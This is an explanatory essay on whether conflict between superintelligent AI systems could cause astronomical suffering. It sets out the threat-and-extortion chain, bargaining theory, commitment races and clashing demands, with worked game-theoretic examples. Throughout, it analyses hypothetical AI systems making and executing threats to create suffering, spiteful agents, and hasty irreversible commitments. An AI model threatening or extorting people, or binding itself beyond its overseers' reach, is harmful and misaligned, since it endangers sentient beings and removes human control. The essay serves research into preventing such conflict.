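# Would conflict between superintelligent systems cause astronomical suffering? The skeptical arguments and the replies

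## The claim in dispute and the steps it depends on

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, meaning amounts that are large compared with all the suffering expected in the future anyway. A war or famine on Earth falls well short of this. The usual scenario is a civilization that has spread through space and contains enormous numbers of minds, biological or digital, whose lives consist mostly of pain. Nothing like this has ever happened, but *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, cites factory farming as a precedent because this single development plausibly accounts for a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 the figure was about 70 billion.

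DiGiovanni sorts s-risks using Tobias Baumann's 2018 typology. Incidental s-risks would be by-products of something else, as when a civilization forces digital minds to do its computing. Natural ones would include the suffering of wild animals on planets that no one ever visits. In agential ones, somebody causes the suffering on purpose. The agent could be a sadistic dictator with advanced technology, or an AI system that creates suffering as a tactic in a conflict with another AI system, though neither system wants suffering for its own sake. The dispute is over whether superintelligent systems (AI systems far more capable than any human) would ever use this tactic on a large scale.

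### Threats and trades

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. This is a threat, meaning a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. The situation has four possible outcomes.

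| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

Only the outcome in the last row destroys anything. It is an executed threat, meaning that the threatener inflicts the harm, rather than one that the target obeys or that turns out to be a bluff. If Alice threatened torture instead of a financial loss, she would still torture no one if Bob paid. Threats therefore lead to astronomical suffering only when someone executes them. A target that gives in still loses resources, perhaps a great many, but Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* treats that loss as a real but separate and smaller problem.

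Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If Bob knows that she cares only about money and that they won't deal with each other again, he can expect her to walk away. To frighten him, she needs a credible commitment, which binds her future conduct in a way Bob has good reason to believe. She might wire the button to a timer that only his payment can stop, and let him inspect the wiring. An AI system might have better means. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of a system that deploys subagents bound to instructions the other side can audit. Such commitments are not inherently harmful, since they would also let two AI systems trust each other's promises.

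Extortion is using a threat to gain something, measured against what would have happened if the threatener had simply pursued its own goals. Without that baseline, extortion is hard to tell from trade because, as Baumann points out, its payoffs have the same structure as ordinary haggling, in which both sides do better with a deal than without one. Suppose Alice runs a farm that treats its animals badly because that is the cheapest way to run it. If Bob, who cares about animals, pays her to change her methods, that is trade, and both are better off than if they had never met. It would be extortion if Alice had no use for a farm but threatened to start one, with as much cruelty as possible, unless Bob paid her. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a similar case to suggest a rough test for extortion, which is that Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been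 without Alice, whether or not he pays.

The test can give odd results. Baumann observes that a law punishing people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default have walked past, even though the average person gains from having such a law. Some threats are not extortion, since an agent that threatens to strike back if attacked may only want to be left alone. Baumann concentrates on extortion for simplicity but finds threats of retaliation about as worrying, because they do the same damage when carried out.

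### What the proponents claim

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research group devoted to reducing s-risks from AI. In 2019, it stated that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

A threat has to aim at something the target cares about. If the target cares about the welfare of every sentient being, a threat "against altruistic values" is a threat to make sentient beings suffer, and the more the target cares, the more effective the threat. "Strategic" means that the threatener uses suffering as an instrument and may otherwise be indifferent to it. "Expected" suffering is suffering weighted by its probability, so the claim could be true even if hardly any threats were ever carried out, provided that the few exceptions were large enough. Showing only that such suffering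 is unlikely therefore doesn't refute the claim.

The argument focuses on conflict because most goals an AI system might end up with have nothing to do with suffering, and DiGiovanni accepts that any given agent is unlikely to have creating suffering as a goal. An indifferent system might kill everyone to get their resources, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive and in pain unless it were in conflict with an agent that cares about pain.

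In a later overview of its work on interactions between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk again ranks several agential s-risks among the largest in expectation. It concedes that "some very smart people disagree", and it assumes, without fully arguing for it, that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to deserve attention. Most of the skeptics' arguments challenge this large assumption.

### The chain

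The conflict pathway is a chain of six steps from a dispute between powerful AI systems to astronomical suffering, through threats that are carried out.

1. Several agents of comparable power exist at the same time.
2. Their goals are opposed, and at least one of them, the target, cares about suffering, either on its own account or because it acts for people who do.
3. Another agent, the threatener, threatens to create suffering unless the target gives something up.
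4. No deal follows. The target refuses, or the two sides have already made incompatible commitments, binding demands that cannot all be met. Two AI systems that had each locked in a claim to 60% of the same resource would be in this position.
5. The threatener really does what it threatened, although this now costs it something and can no longer win the concession it wanted.
6. The resulting suffering is astronomical in scale.

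If any one of these fails, this route to an s-risk is closed, though sadism and the other routes stay open.

The most familiar skeptical argument, an objection to step 4, is that capable agents would settle. A destructive conflict leaves every party worse off than some other outcome they could have reached, and superintelligent negotiators would presumably find that better outcome. Proponents reply that even rational parties sometimes fight, for instance because each knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other cannot check.

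Two further arguments concern the threat itself. The first is that a known refusal policy, a commitment never to give in to extortion, leaves the threatener nothing to gain, so it makes no threat (step 3). The second is that successful threats are seldom carried out, because the target gives in, and so step 5 is never reached. Both arguments have some merit, but they can't simply be combined, because the first assumes a target that never gives in and the second assumes one that does. Giving in encourages more threats. A refusal policy should reduce their number, but any threat made despite the policy has already met the refusal that step 4 requires.

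Another objection to step 3 is that even a determined extortionist might prefer to threaten something other than suffering. It would have to convince the target that the minds it proposes to create would really feel pain, which may be hard, and a threat that nobody believes is not worth making. Creating such minds also uses up resources that the extortionist wants for its own purposes, which gives it a reason not to carry out the threat, especially on an astronomical scale. The target might also have adopted a surrogate goal, an added goal that doesn't matter to those it acts for, so that extortionists threaten that goal instead of threatening to cause suffering.

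Steps 1 and 2 get less discussion than they deserve. If a single system defeats its rivals and locks in its own goals, which DiGiovanni treats as a serious possibility, there may be nobody left to threaten it. And if all the powerful systems are indifferent to suffering, threats to cause it won't influence them. So the pathway requires that efforts to give AI systems humane values have at least partly succeeded, or that humane people still control something worth extorting. Neither is true in the more common stories of AI catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that catastrophic conflict could also break out between systems that each serve their own human principals faithfully.

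### Who is on each side

The proponents are few and mostly know one another's work. Jesse Clifton wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) research agenda on conflict. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals while at CLR in 2016, and Baumann published the first account of them in 2017. Oesterheld later developed the idea into a formal theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni now leads CLR's research on these. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that very limited capacity is holding the work back. It also describes a second line of research, on malevolent personas in AI models, that has little to do with bargaining.

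DiGiovanni also grants the skeptics that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. He worries that early systems, or the humans supervising them, could hastily make a crude commitment that permanently rules the option out. Both he and the skeptics expect superintelligent agents to settle in the normal case, but they disagree about how much the exceptions matter.

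Few skeptics have attacked the pathway step by step in print. More often they accept that it is possible but give it low priority. One example is *‘S-risks’*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of why it gives extinction priority. Among the possible grounds for optimism, the profile mentions that agents in general strive for happiness and away from suffering. That may be some comfort about sadism or neglect, but very little about threats, because a threat of suffering works when the target wants to avoid suffering, and the threatener's own tastes matter little. The profile covers s-risks of every kind, and 80,000 Hours adds that it is hard to know with fewer than 50 people in the world working on them.

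Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh suffering against happiness, not about AI systems, so two people could agree on every step in the chain and still disagree about what to work on. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a proponent would accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million. A commenter replied that he focuses on positive experience and thinks about s-risks only when they are so universal that they amount to existential risks.

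Forethought, a research organization separate from CLR, is harder to classify. It worries that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain with one another, especially on moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. It also says that it hasn't studied the subject closely and that very little has been written publicly. It attributes this partly to researchers' reluctance to share their findings, since learning about threats can make them more likely. This caution is understandable, but it means outsiders may be judging the proponents' case without having seen all of it.

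### What there is to go on

No superintelligent agents exist, so nobody has observed two of them bargaining. DiGiovanni himself lists the lack of direct empirical evidence among the general reasons to think s-risks very improbable. For conflict between superintelligent systems, however, that lack tells us little, because we would have no direct evidence today whether or not the danger was real. The dispute has to rest on game theory, analogy and experiments with current AI systems.

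Game theory is good for showing what follows from given assumptions, but much less good for choosing them. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat. But it seems just as plausible at first sight that the threatener visibly commits to carrying out the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in.

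Analogies with human conflict have a similar problem. Strategic threats created great danger during the Cold War, but the two hostile powers never carried out their nuclear threats against each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system falsely reported an American launch, to show that mistaken observations can bring a conflict close. We can't infer from the analogy whether machines that can inspect one another's workings would make the same kind of mistake.

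The experiments so far are modest. In one that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, Julian Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents in separate runs, then paired agents from different runs. The pairs did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. They did worse in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which both players want to go to the same concert but each prefers a different one. In that game, they often reached an outcome worse for both than another they could have reached. This bears on step 4 because it shows that agents able to cooperate can still fail to do so when they have learned different ideas of what cooperation requires. However, the agents were far from superintelligent, and none threatened another.

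CLR has since turned to language models. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether current models reason or behave in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, for example by endorsing irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer to future ones.

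## Why capable agents might settle instead of fighting

Both sides in a war would have done better to agree beforehand on the division it ends in. This is the core of the skeptics' case against step 4 of the chain, and it requires only that AI systems dislike losing what they could have kept, even if they aren't kind and share no goals.

The puzzle is older than AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states led by rational people fight, given that war harms everyone. He complained that most existing explanations show only that war can look attractive, without explaining what stops the leaders from finding a bargain that both would prefer.

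### The range of possible settlements

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole prize, and each loses 10 from the war whoever wins. (These numbers are illustrative. Fearon's version has a prize of $100 and costs of $20.) Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. A should accept any share above 40, and B should accept any division that gives A less than 60, so both do better with any settlement in that range than with war.

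If A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both sides prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war. If A becomes stronger, the range moves in A's favor but stays the same width. For example, if A has a 90% chance of winning and war would cost each side 10% of the prize, A would get between 80% and 100% in a settlement. The range widens as war becomes more destructive, so two sides facing mutual ruin have many deals to choose from. This is a problem for the proponents, who worry about the most destructive conflicts. However, only costs that A or B cares about widen the range, and the suffering of bystanders may not be among them.

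The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, and both sides must know that there is, even if their estimates differ. Neither side can have a taste for gambling. The prize must also be divisible, and Fearon defends this assumption by pointing out that states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts instead of fighting over them. Where states do treat something as indivisible, such as a throne, he mostly blames domestic politics. AI systems disputing energy or matter should find the prize easier to divide. Their attitude to risk is harder to predict. A system whose project needs nearly the whole prize would find half of it almost worthless, and might prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed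 half.

Skeptics can also appeal to nature. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from natural examples that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. The post is about humans and AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). Its claim may well be true of most encounters, but the proponents already accept that agents usually settle. Few animals can also pressure a rival by harming something far away that the rival cares about.

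### How rational sides end up at war

The proponents' reply starts from Fearon's own solution to his puzzle. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, asks when research on preventing conflict between AGIs would be useful. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton explains how agents that maximize expected utility could still reach an outcome that all of them like less than some other. Clifton concedes that this definition of conflict covers a good deal of harmless waste as well as catastrophe. The two main causes, both from Fearon, are private information (what only one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight) and the inability to make binding promises.

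To see how private information can lead to war, suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that A would win with probability 0.7 if B is weak but only 0.4 if B is strong, and A can't tell which it is facing. Each side again loses 10 by fighting. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight over. A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20 from a war, so it will accept any demand up to 80. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it will fight over any demand above 50. A can demand 50, which B will accept either way. Or it can demand 80, which gets it 80 if B is weak but leads to a war if B is strong, from which A expects 40 − 10 = 30.

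If q is the probability that B is weak, the bold demand is worth 80q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 50q to A, which is more than 50 whenever q is above 0.4. If q is 0.5, demanding 80 is worth 55, and the chance of war is 50%. Neither side has made a mistake. If B turns out to be strong, both would have preferred any settlement giving A between 30 and 50 to the war they get, but A knowingly took that risk because the bold demand was worth more on average.

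A more intelligent A would make the same demand, because skill at bargaining doesn't reveal how strong B is. Intelligence would help if it let A work out B's strength from other evidence. So the simple form of the skeptical argument, that clever agents would find the deal, is wrong. But A is more cautious when war would cause heavy losses. The table varies those losses while keeping the probabilities of winning the same.

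| Cost of war to each side | Safe demand | Bold demand | A risks war if the chance that B is weak is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 40% |
| 20 | 60 | 90 | 57% |
| 30 | 70 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 90 | 100 | 91% |

At a cost of 60, even a strong B would rather hand over everything than fight, so the risk of war disappears. This peace is very one-sided, and it depends on A being the only one who can make a demand.

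B can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would announce the same thing. If A believed such announcements and lowered its demand to 50, a weak B could raise its share from 20 to 50 by lying, so A has to ignore them. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. The German foreign secretary cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talk, because a bluffer would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely.

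Sometimes a side prefers to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, and Fearon thinks it might have shared what it knew if that could have made the Russians more willing to compromise. But states rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy that has seen them is harder to beat.

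Two sides that can't make binding promises may go to war even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A would win today with probability 0.7, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will be 0.3. War today is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave A 70 and B 30. But next year B could expect 60 from a war and would no longer accept 30. A foresees this and attacks while it is still the stronger side. Fearon argues that the shift in power isn't enough to explain such a war, since B could prevent it if it could bind itself to the original terms. Such shifts might be large and fast among AI systems if some improve themselves more quickly than others.

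### What AI systems could do about it

Governments can't prove what they would be willing to fight for, and no court can reliably hold them to a treaty. AI systems may be much better able to solve both problems, and that possibility makes the skeptical argument serious again.

One remedy is inspection. Clifton describes AI systems that copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until the counterparts are satisfied that they understand what the original has committed to. In the example where q is 0.5, A could offer to demand only 45 from any B that let A verify its strength. A strong B would then get 55 instead of 50, A's expected payoff would rise from 55 to 62.5, and there would be no war. Any B that refused the inspection would reveal that it was weak.

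The same reasoning works when there are many degrees of strength. The strongest agents reveal their strength because weaker opponents will then give in without a fight. Everyone now knows that the agents still hiding are not the strongest, so the next strongest have nothing to gain from hiding either, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. It fails when disclosure is dangerous, as in Clifton's example of an agent that can't reveal its strength without also revealing a secret military technology, which the other side could then use against it.

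In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton address this case by having the agent reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that has already bound itself to a particular agreement. In the example, the counterpart first commits not to exploit the secret technology. The two sides then hold a lottery for the prize, in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war, but without the war's losses. Alternatively, copies of the two agents could inspect each other and send back only the facts needed for a bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning a combination of strategies that wastes nothing and that neither agent could gain by abandoning on its own.

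These schemes need an unusual kind of commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player unconditionally commits to cooperate, the other can defect at its expense. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the solution that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which each player's commitment is conditional on the commitments of the others. We can picture such a commitment as a short program that reads the other player's program before acting, then cooperates if the other program would cooperate with it and defects otherwise.

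Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. A player facing a program that cooperates only if its opponent does can't get the 5, so it cooperates and gets 3 rather than defecting and getting 1. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea back to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's. Clifton reports that when both players can do this and can also randomize together, agents with no private information can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

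The most ambitious remedy is for the two sides to build a successor together, with the goal of carrying out their treaty, and hand control to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". It would suit A if A expects to grow weaker relative to B, because a successor built to devote 70% of the prize to A's goals and 30% to B's would keep doing so however strong B might otherwise have become. A would then no longer have a reason to attack today.

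If all of this worked, neither of Fearon's explanations would give two superintelligent systems a reason to fight. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing one's commitments or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. A modern AI system is also largely a huge collection of learned numbers, and even the people who trained it can't simply read off what it will do. In theory, too, agents may fail to reach an efficient equilibrium that is available to them, because each must choose its own program while guessing what the other will choose. Clifton mentions, as an implausible case, an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects its counterpart of punishing cooperative programs.

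### Early systems under pressure

Much of the proponents' reply is about timing. Clifton imagines AI systems that are opaque to one another but could redesign themselves, or build successors, to be more transparent. The work might be slow and difficult. A system that spent months on it could fall fatally behind a rival that spent that time becoming more powerful, so both might put it off. Clifton finds this most plausible early on, when several systems are still competing for position.

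Early systems might also lack the abilities they need to reach a settlement. They might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design a complete successor, examine an opponent's inner workings, or foresee where their own way of bargaining will lead. In the meantime, Clifton argues, AI systems might be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment. This order of events is plausible because breaking something usually takes less understanding than proving to a suspicious rival that you won't. States, for example, had nuclear weapons long before they agreed on ways to inspect one another's arsenals.

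This reply weakens more than any other as capability grows, because it describes a period that ends once systems can inspect each other and build trustworthy successors. The systems of that period would also probably control only part of one planet, so an early failure could lead to astronomical suffering only if its effects lasted until the parties, or whatever replaced them, controlled far more resources. Clifton answers that early systems might lock in catastrophic commitments or start reasoning about bargaining in a way that corrupts their later reasoning. Skeptics can respond that more capable successors would notice the waste and renegotiate. A commitment that its maker can undo would probably not last long, so the reply depends on early systems making commitments they can't undo.

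### The dispute over idealized superintelligence

An exchange on the web forum LessWrong shows that the case for settling depends heavily on what one means by a superintelligence. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argues that if people find ways for AI systems to avoid destructive conflict, every somewhat rational system will adopt them to avoid missing out on gains from trade. It compares these methods to escrow, in which a third party holds the goods until both sides have delivered, so that people who don't trust each other can trade instead of fighting.

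One commenter took this optimism further and concluded that the research was pointless. The commenter argued that a superintelligence has every incentive to be good at bargaining, so it won't need humans to teach it the best bargaining mathematics, and we shouldn't expect to beat it at that. The commenter also found it strange to imagine a war that lasts forever, because if both sides saw it coming, neither would have a reason to start it.

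The respondent replied that this idealizes superintelligence. Ten or more years earlier, people could reach firm conclusions only by assuming perfect play on all sides. Now, the respondent thought, superintelligent systems will probably be advanced successors of language models like GPT-4, and we can study what bargaining habits their training is likely to give them. They might apply those habits in some situations without reflection. The respondent expected such systems to be about as flawed as the National Security Agency or the US Department of Defense, though in different ways. An aggressor might misjudge its opponent or make a mistake while readying its weapons, and the victim might misjudge the aggressor. The respondent also thought that if developers trained enough systems, perhaps more than a third, to use the same bargaining solution, later systems might adopt it as the obvious choice.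 Developers would have to do this before the training data for the decisive systems was final.

The commenter is probably right that humans have little to teach a mature superintelligence about bargaining, but this supports the skeptics less than it seems to. In the example with a weak or strong B, A bargained as well as anyone could and still risked a war. A system has an incentive to do well for itself, which is not the same as an incentive to avoid waste. The reply has a weakness too, because a system's origins are much better evidence of where it starts than of where it ends up. If a habit acquired in training keeps wasting a system's resources, and the system can modify itself, it has good reason to get rid of the habit. But it would have no such reason to drop something like a fixed idea of a fair share if training had made that idea part of what it wants, because it wouldn't see the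 idea as an error.

The number of systems also matters. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* points out that even if AI systems are generally excellent at coordinating, a single one that isn't could start a war, and that it might need only about 1% of the power of the others. If there were ten powerful systems, and each of the 45 pairs independently had a 99% chance of staying at peace, the chance that all of them would stay at peace would be 0.99 to the power of 45, or about 64%. This calculation is crude, because the pairs wouldn't be independent and nine cooperative systems could probably restrain a tenth that was much weaker. Still, the skeptics need something close to "no capable agents ever fight", which is a stronger claim than "capable agents usually settle".

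### Whether mature systems could read each other

Greater capability might not make every agent easy to understand. Clifton suggests that in the far future, the willingness of whole civilizations of AI systems to fight may depend on too many factors to summarize. Discovering it might require resource-intensive simulations of what they would do in various situations. Even then, it could be hard to check that the other side had handed over its real private information, because an inspector who has examined a copy in detail still needs some assurance that it matches the original.

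It isn't obvious how this problem changes as systems become more capable, because inspectors get better but what they inspect gets larger and more complicated. A settlement may not need complete knowledge, however, which helps the skeptics' case. In A's earlier choice between the safe and the bold demand, suppose that a partial inspection has narrowed A's uncertainty, so that it would win with probability 0.42 against a weak B and 0.40 against a strong one. The bold demand is now 52 and the safe one is still 50. A would be risking a war worth only 30 to gain two extra points, so the bold demand is the better choice only if A is more than 91% sure that B is weak. A rough idea of the other side's strength removes most of the temptation to gamble, provided that the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the costs of war.

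However, Clifton warns that even if perfect disclosure and commitment would end these conflicts, small improvements in either might increase losses along the way. Agents whose commitments are more believable may commit to carrying out threats more often. Clifton says some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal game-theoretic modeling supports this.

### Agents that don't mind fighting

In the cases so far, both sides regard war as a loss. Clifton considers two kinds of agent that might not. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to make another agent's goals fail. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Better bargaining ability doesn't help with either kind, because there may be no deal that the agent prefers to conflict.

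Spite narrows the range of settlements both sides will accept. In the first example, with even odds and costs of 10, that range ran from 40 to 60. Suppose that each side now subtracts from its own payoff a fraction s of what the other side gets. If s is 0.5 for both, the range shrinks to about 46.7 to 53.3, a third of its original width. If s is 1, so that each cares as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, only an exact 50–50 split is left, and it is no better than war for either side. Above 1, no settlement is acceptable to both. If only one side is spiteful, with s = 1, the range is still 50 to 60. It therefore takes a lot of spite on both sides to rule out a deal entirely, but milder spite leaves less room for error, which makes the uncertainty about strength more dangerous.

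Developers would get an agent with s = 1 if they rewarded a system only for the difference between its own score and its opponent's. Clifton worries about training environments like this. If developers select the systems that do best relative to others, a system can succeed by giving up some of its own score to reduce a rival's. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures that can favor spite in nature. Unforgiving agents might also persist. In a simple bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, which Clifton cites, a minority of such agents is evolutionarily stable if being more rational carries a penalty.

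Systems could also pick up such preferences from people. A system that learns by observing human behavior has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In negotiations, for example, people tend to assume that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. A system might take this error for a real wish to see the other side do badly.

Clifton considers it quite unlikely that an agent would lose literally nothing from conflict. That seems right, and developers who know about the problem can avoid training environments that encourage it. But greater capability doesn't weaken this reply, because it gives a system no reason to change what it wants. A superintelligent system that valued its rival's misery would be better at producing it. Such preferences are also among the few causes of conflict that would make an agent want to keep punishing a rival long after the punishment had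 stopped being useful.

An unforgiving agent behaves as if it had bound itself to its demand in advance. Agents with ordinary preferences can end up in the same position if they make incompatible commitments. Clifton acknowledges that even perfect transparency wouldn't entirely prevent this, because agents will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about each other's commitments.

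## Binding demands that clash

Most tools for reaching a settlement work by making commitments easier to believe. The proponents' main reply is that this is also dangerous, because the better two systems are at binding themselves, the harder it is for either to back down once their demands turn out to clash.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain view wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems could face the same incentive with far more at stake.

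The argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless giving in would damage their reputation too much. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. So each wants to commit as early as possible, although both would do better if they took time to learn about the world and each other.

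Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about its rival by the time it commits, not on clock time. An agent that works out what its rival will demand, and then chooses the best response, has in effect let the rival go first. Oddly for an intelligent agent, it may therefore prefer not to find out.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. As an invented example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives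 them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, their demands total about 117 units, and each believes the other is bullying it.

One objection is that such capable systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose while they still know too little, so even a system wiser than we are could make an unforeseen mistake. To the objection that costly fights are rare among humans today, he answers that humans can't bind themselves so easily. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't really commit to it, but an AI system might be able to commit by altering its code. He also thinks some AI systems may be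 harder to retaliate against than humans and may care less about their reputation.

Kokotajlo describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but the problem has proved hard to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can escape its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster. Committing before simulating a rival may protect an agent from manipulation, but two agents that both do this can easily make incompatible commitments.

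### Two demands for 60%

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each claim 60% of a resource, and they can clash without disagreeing about fairness. Each system can lock a successor into its demand but needs time to verify what the other has locked in, so both may commit before either has finished checking.

A small game shows why both might take that risk. Each side demands either 60 or 40 out of 100 and gets what it demands, unless both demand 60, in which case neither gets anything. (The numbers are illustrative. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.)

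| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

A should demand 40 if it expects B to demand 60, and 60 if it expects B to demand 40. So there are two equilibria in which one side gets 60 and the other gets 40, and nothing in the game favors one over the other. In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If B demands 60 with probability q, A gets 60(1 − q) on average by demanding 60, and always gets 40 by demanding 40. These are equal when q is 1/3. So if each side demands 60 with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and they clash in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of cases.

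Each side expects 40 from this equilibrium, the same as it would get by always demanding 40. On average, 20 of the 100 units are wasted. Clashes account for about 11 of these, and the other 9 come from cases where both sides demand only 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

The figure of one in nine would fall if a clash did more damage, and it assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to demand 60, so it isn't a forecast. Real agents would have to guess. A should demand 60 whenever it thinks the chance that B will do so is below 1/3. If each side mistakenly puts the other's chance of demanding 60 at 20%, each correctly calculates from that belief that it can expect 48 from demanding 60, so both demand 60 and a clash is certain.

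Faster verification would make clashes less likely, but the race to commit reduces that benefit. Suppose each side commits at a random moment within 100 hours, and demands 60 unless it has already verified that the other has claimed 60, in which case it demands 40. If verification takes 10 hours, there is a 19% chance that they commit less than 10 hours apart and both demand 60. If verification takes one hour, the chance of a clash falls to about 2%. But both sides have a reason to hurry, and if both commit within the first hour, a one-hour check comes too late.

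If A demands 60 but will back down when the other side has made an incompatible commitment, a rival who knows this has an incentive to demand 60 too. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that this incentive can cause a clash even between programs that read each other's source code. For example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting between the people they work for. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. A flexible program insists on its own side's favorite slot unless it meets a program that always insists on the other side's favorite, in which case it gives way. If each side is confident enough that the other will submit the flexible program, its best choice is to submit one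 that always insists, so both do and the meeting doesn't take place.

### Agreeing on what happens after a clash

The skeptics can answer that agents don't need to prevent every clash if they agree beforehand on what to do when one happens. Clifton mentions one possibility, a hierarchy of commitments in which parties that clash at one level bargain again at the next. If each round independently failed one time in nine, three rounds would all fail only once in 729 cases. But both sides would probably be bolder in the earlier rounds if they knew another was coming.

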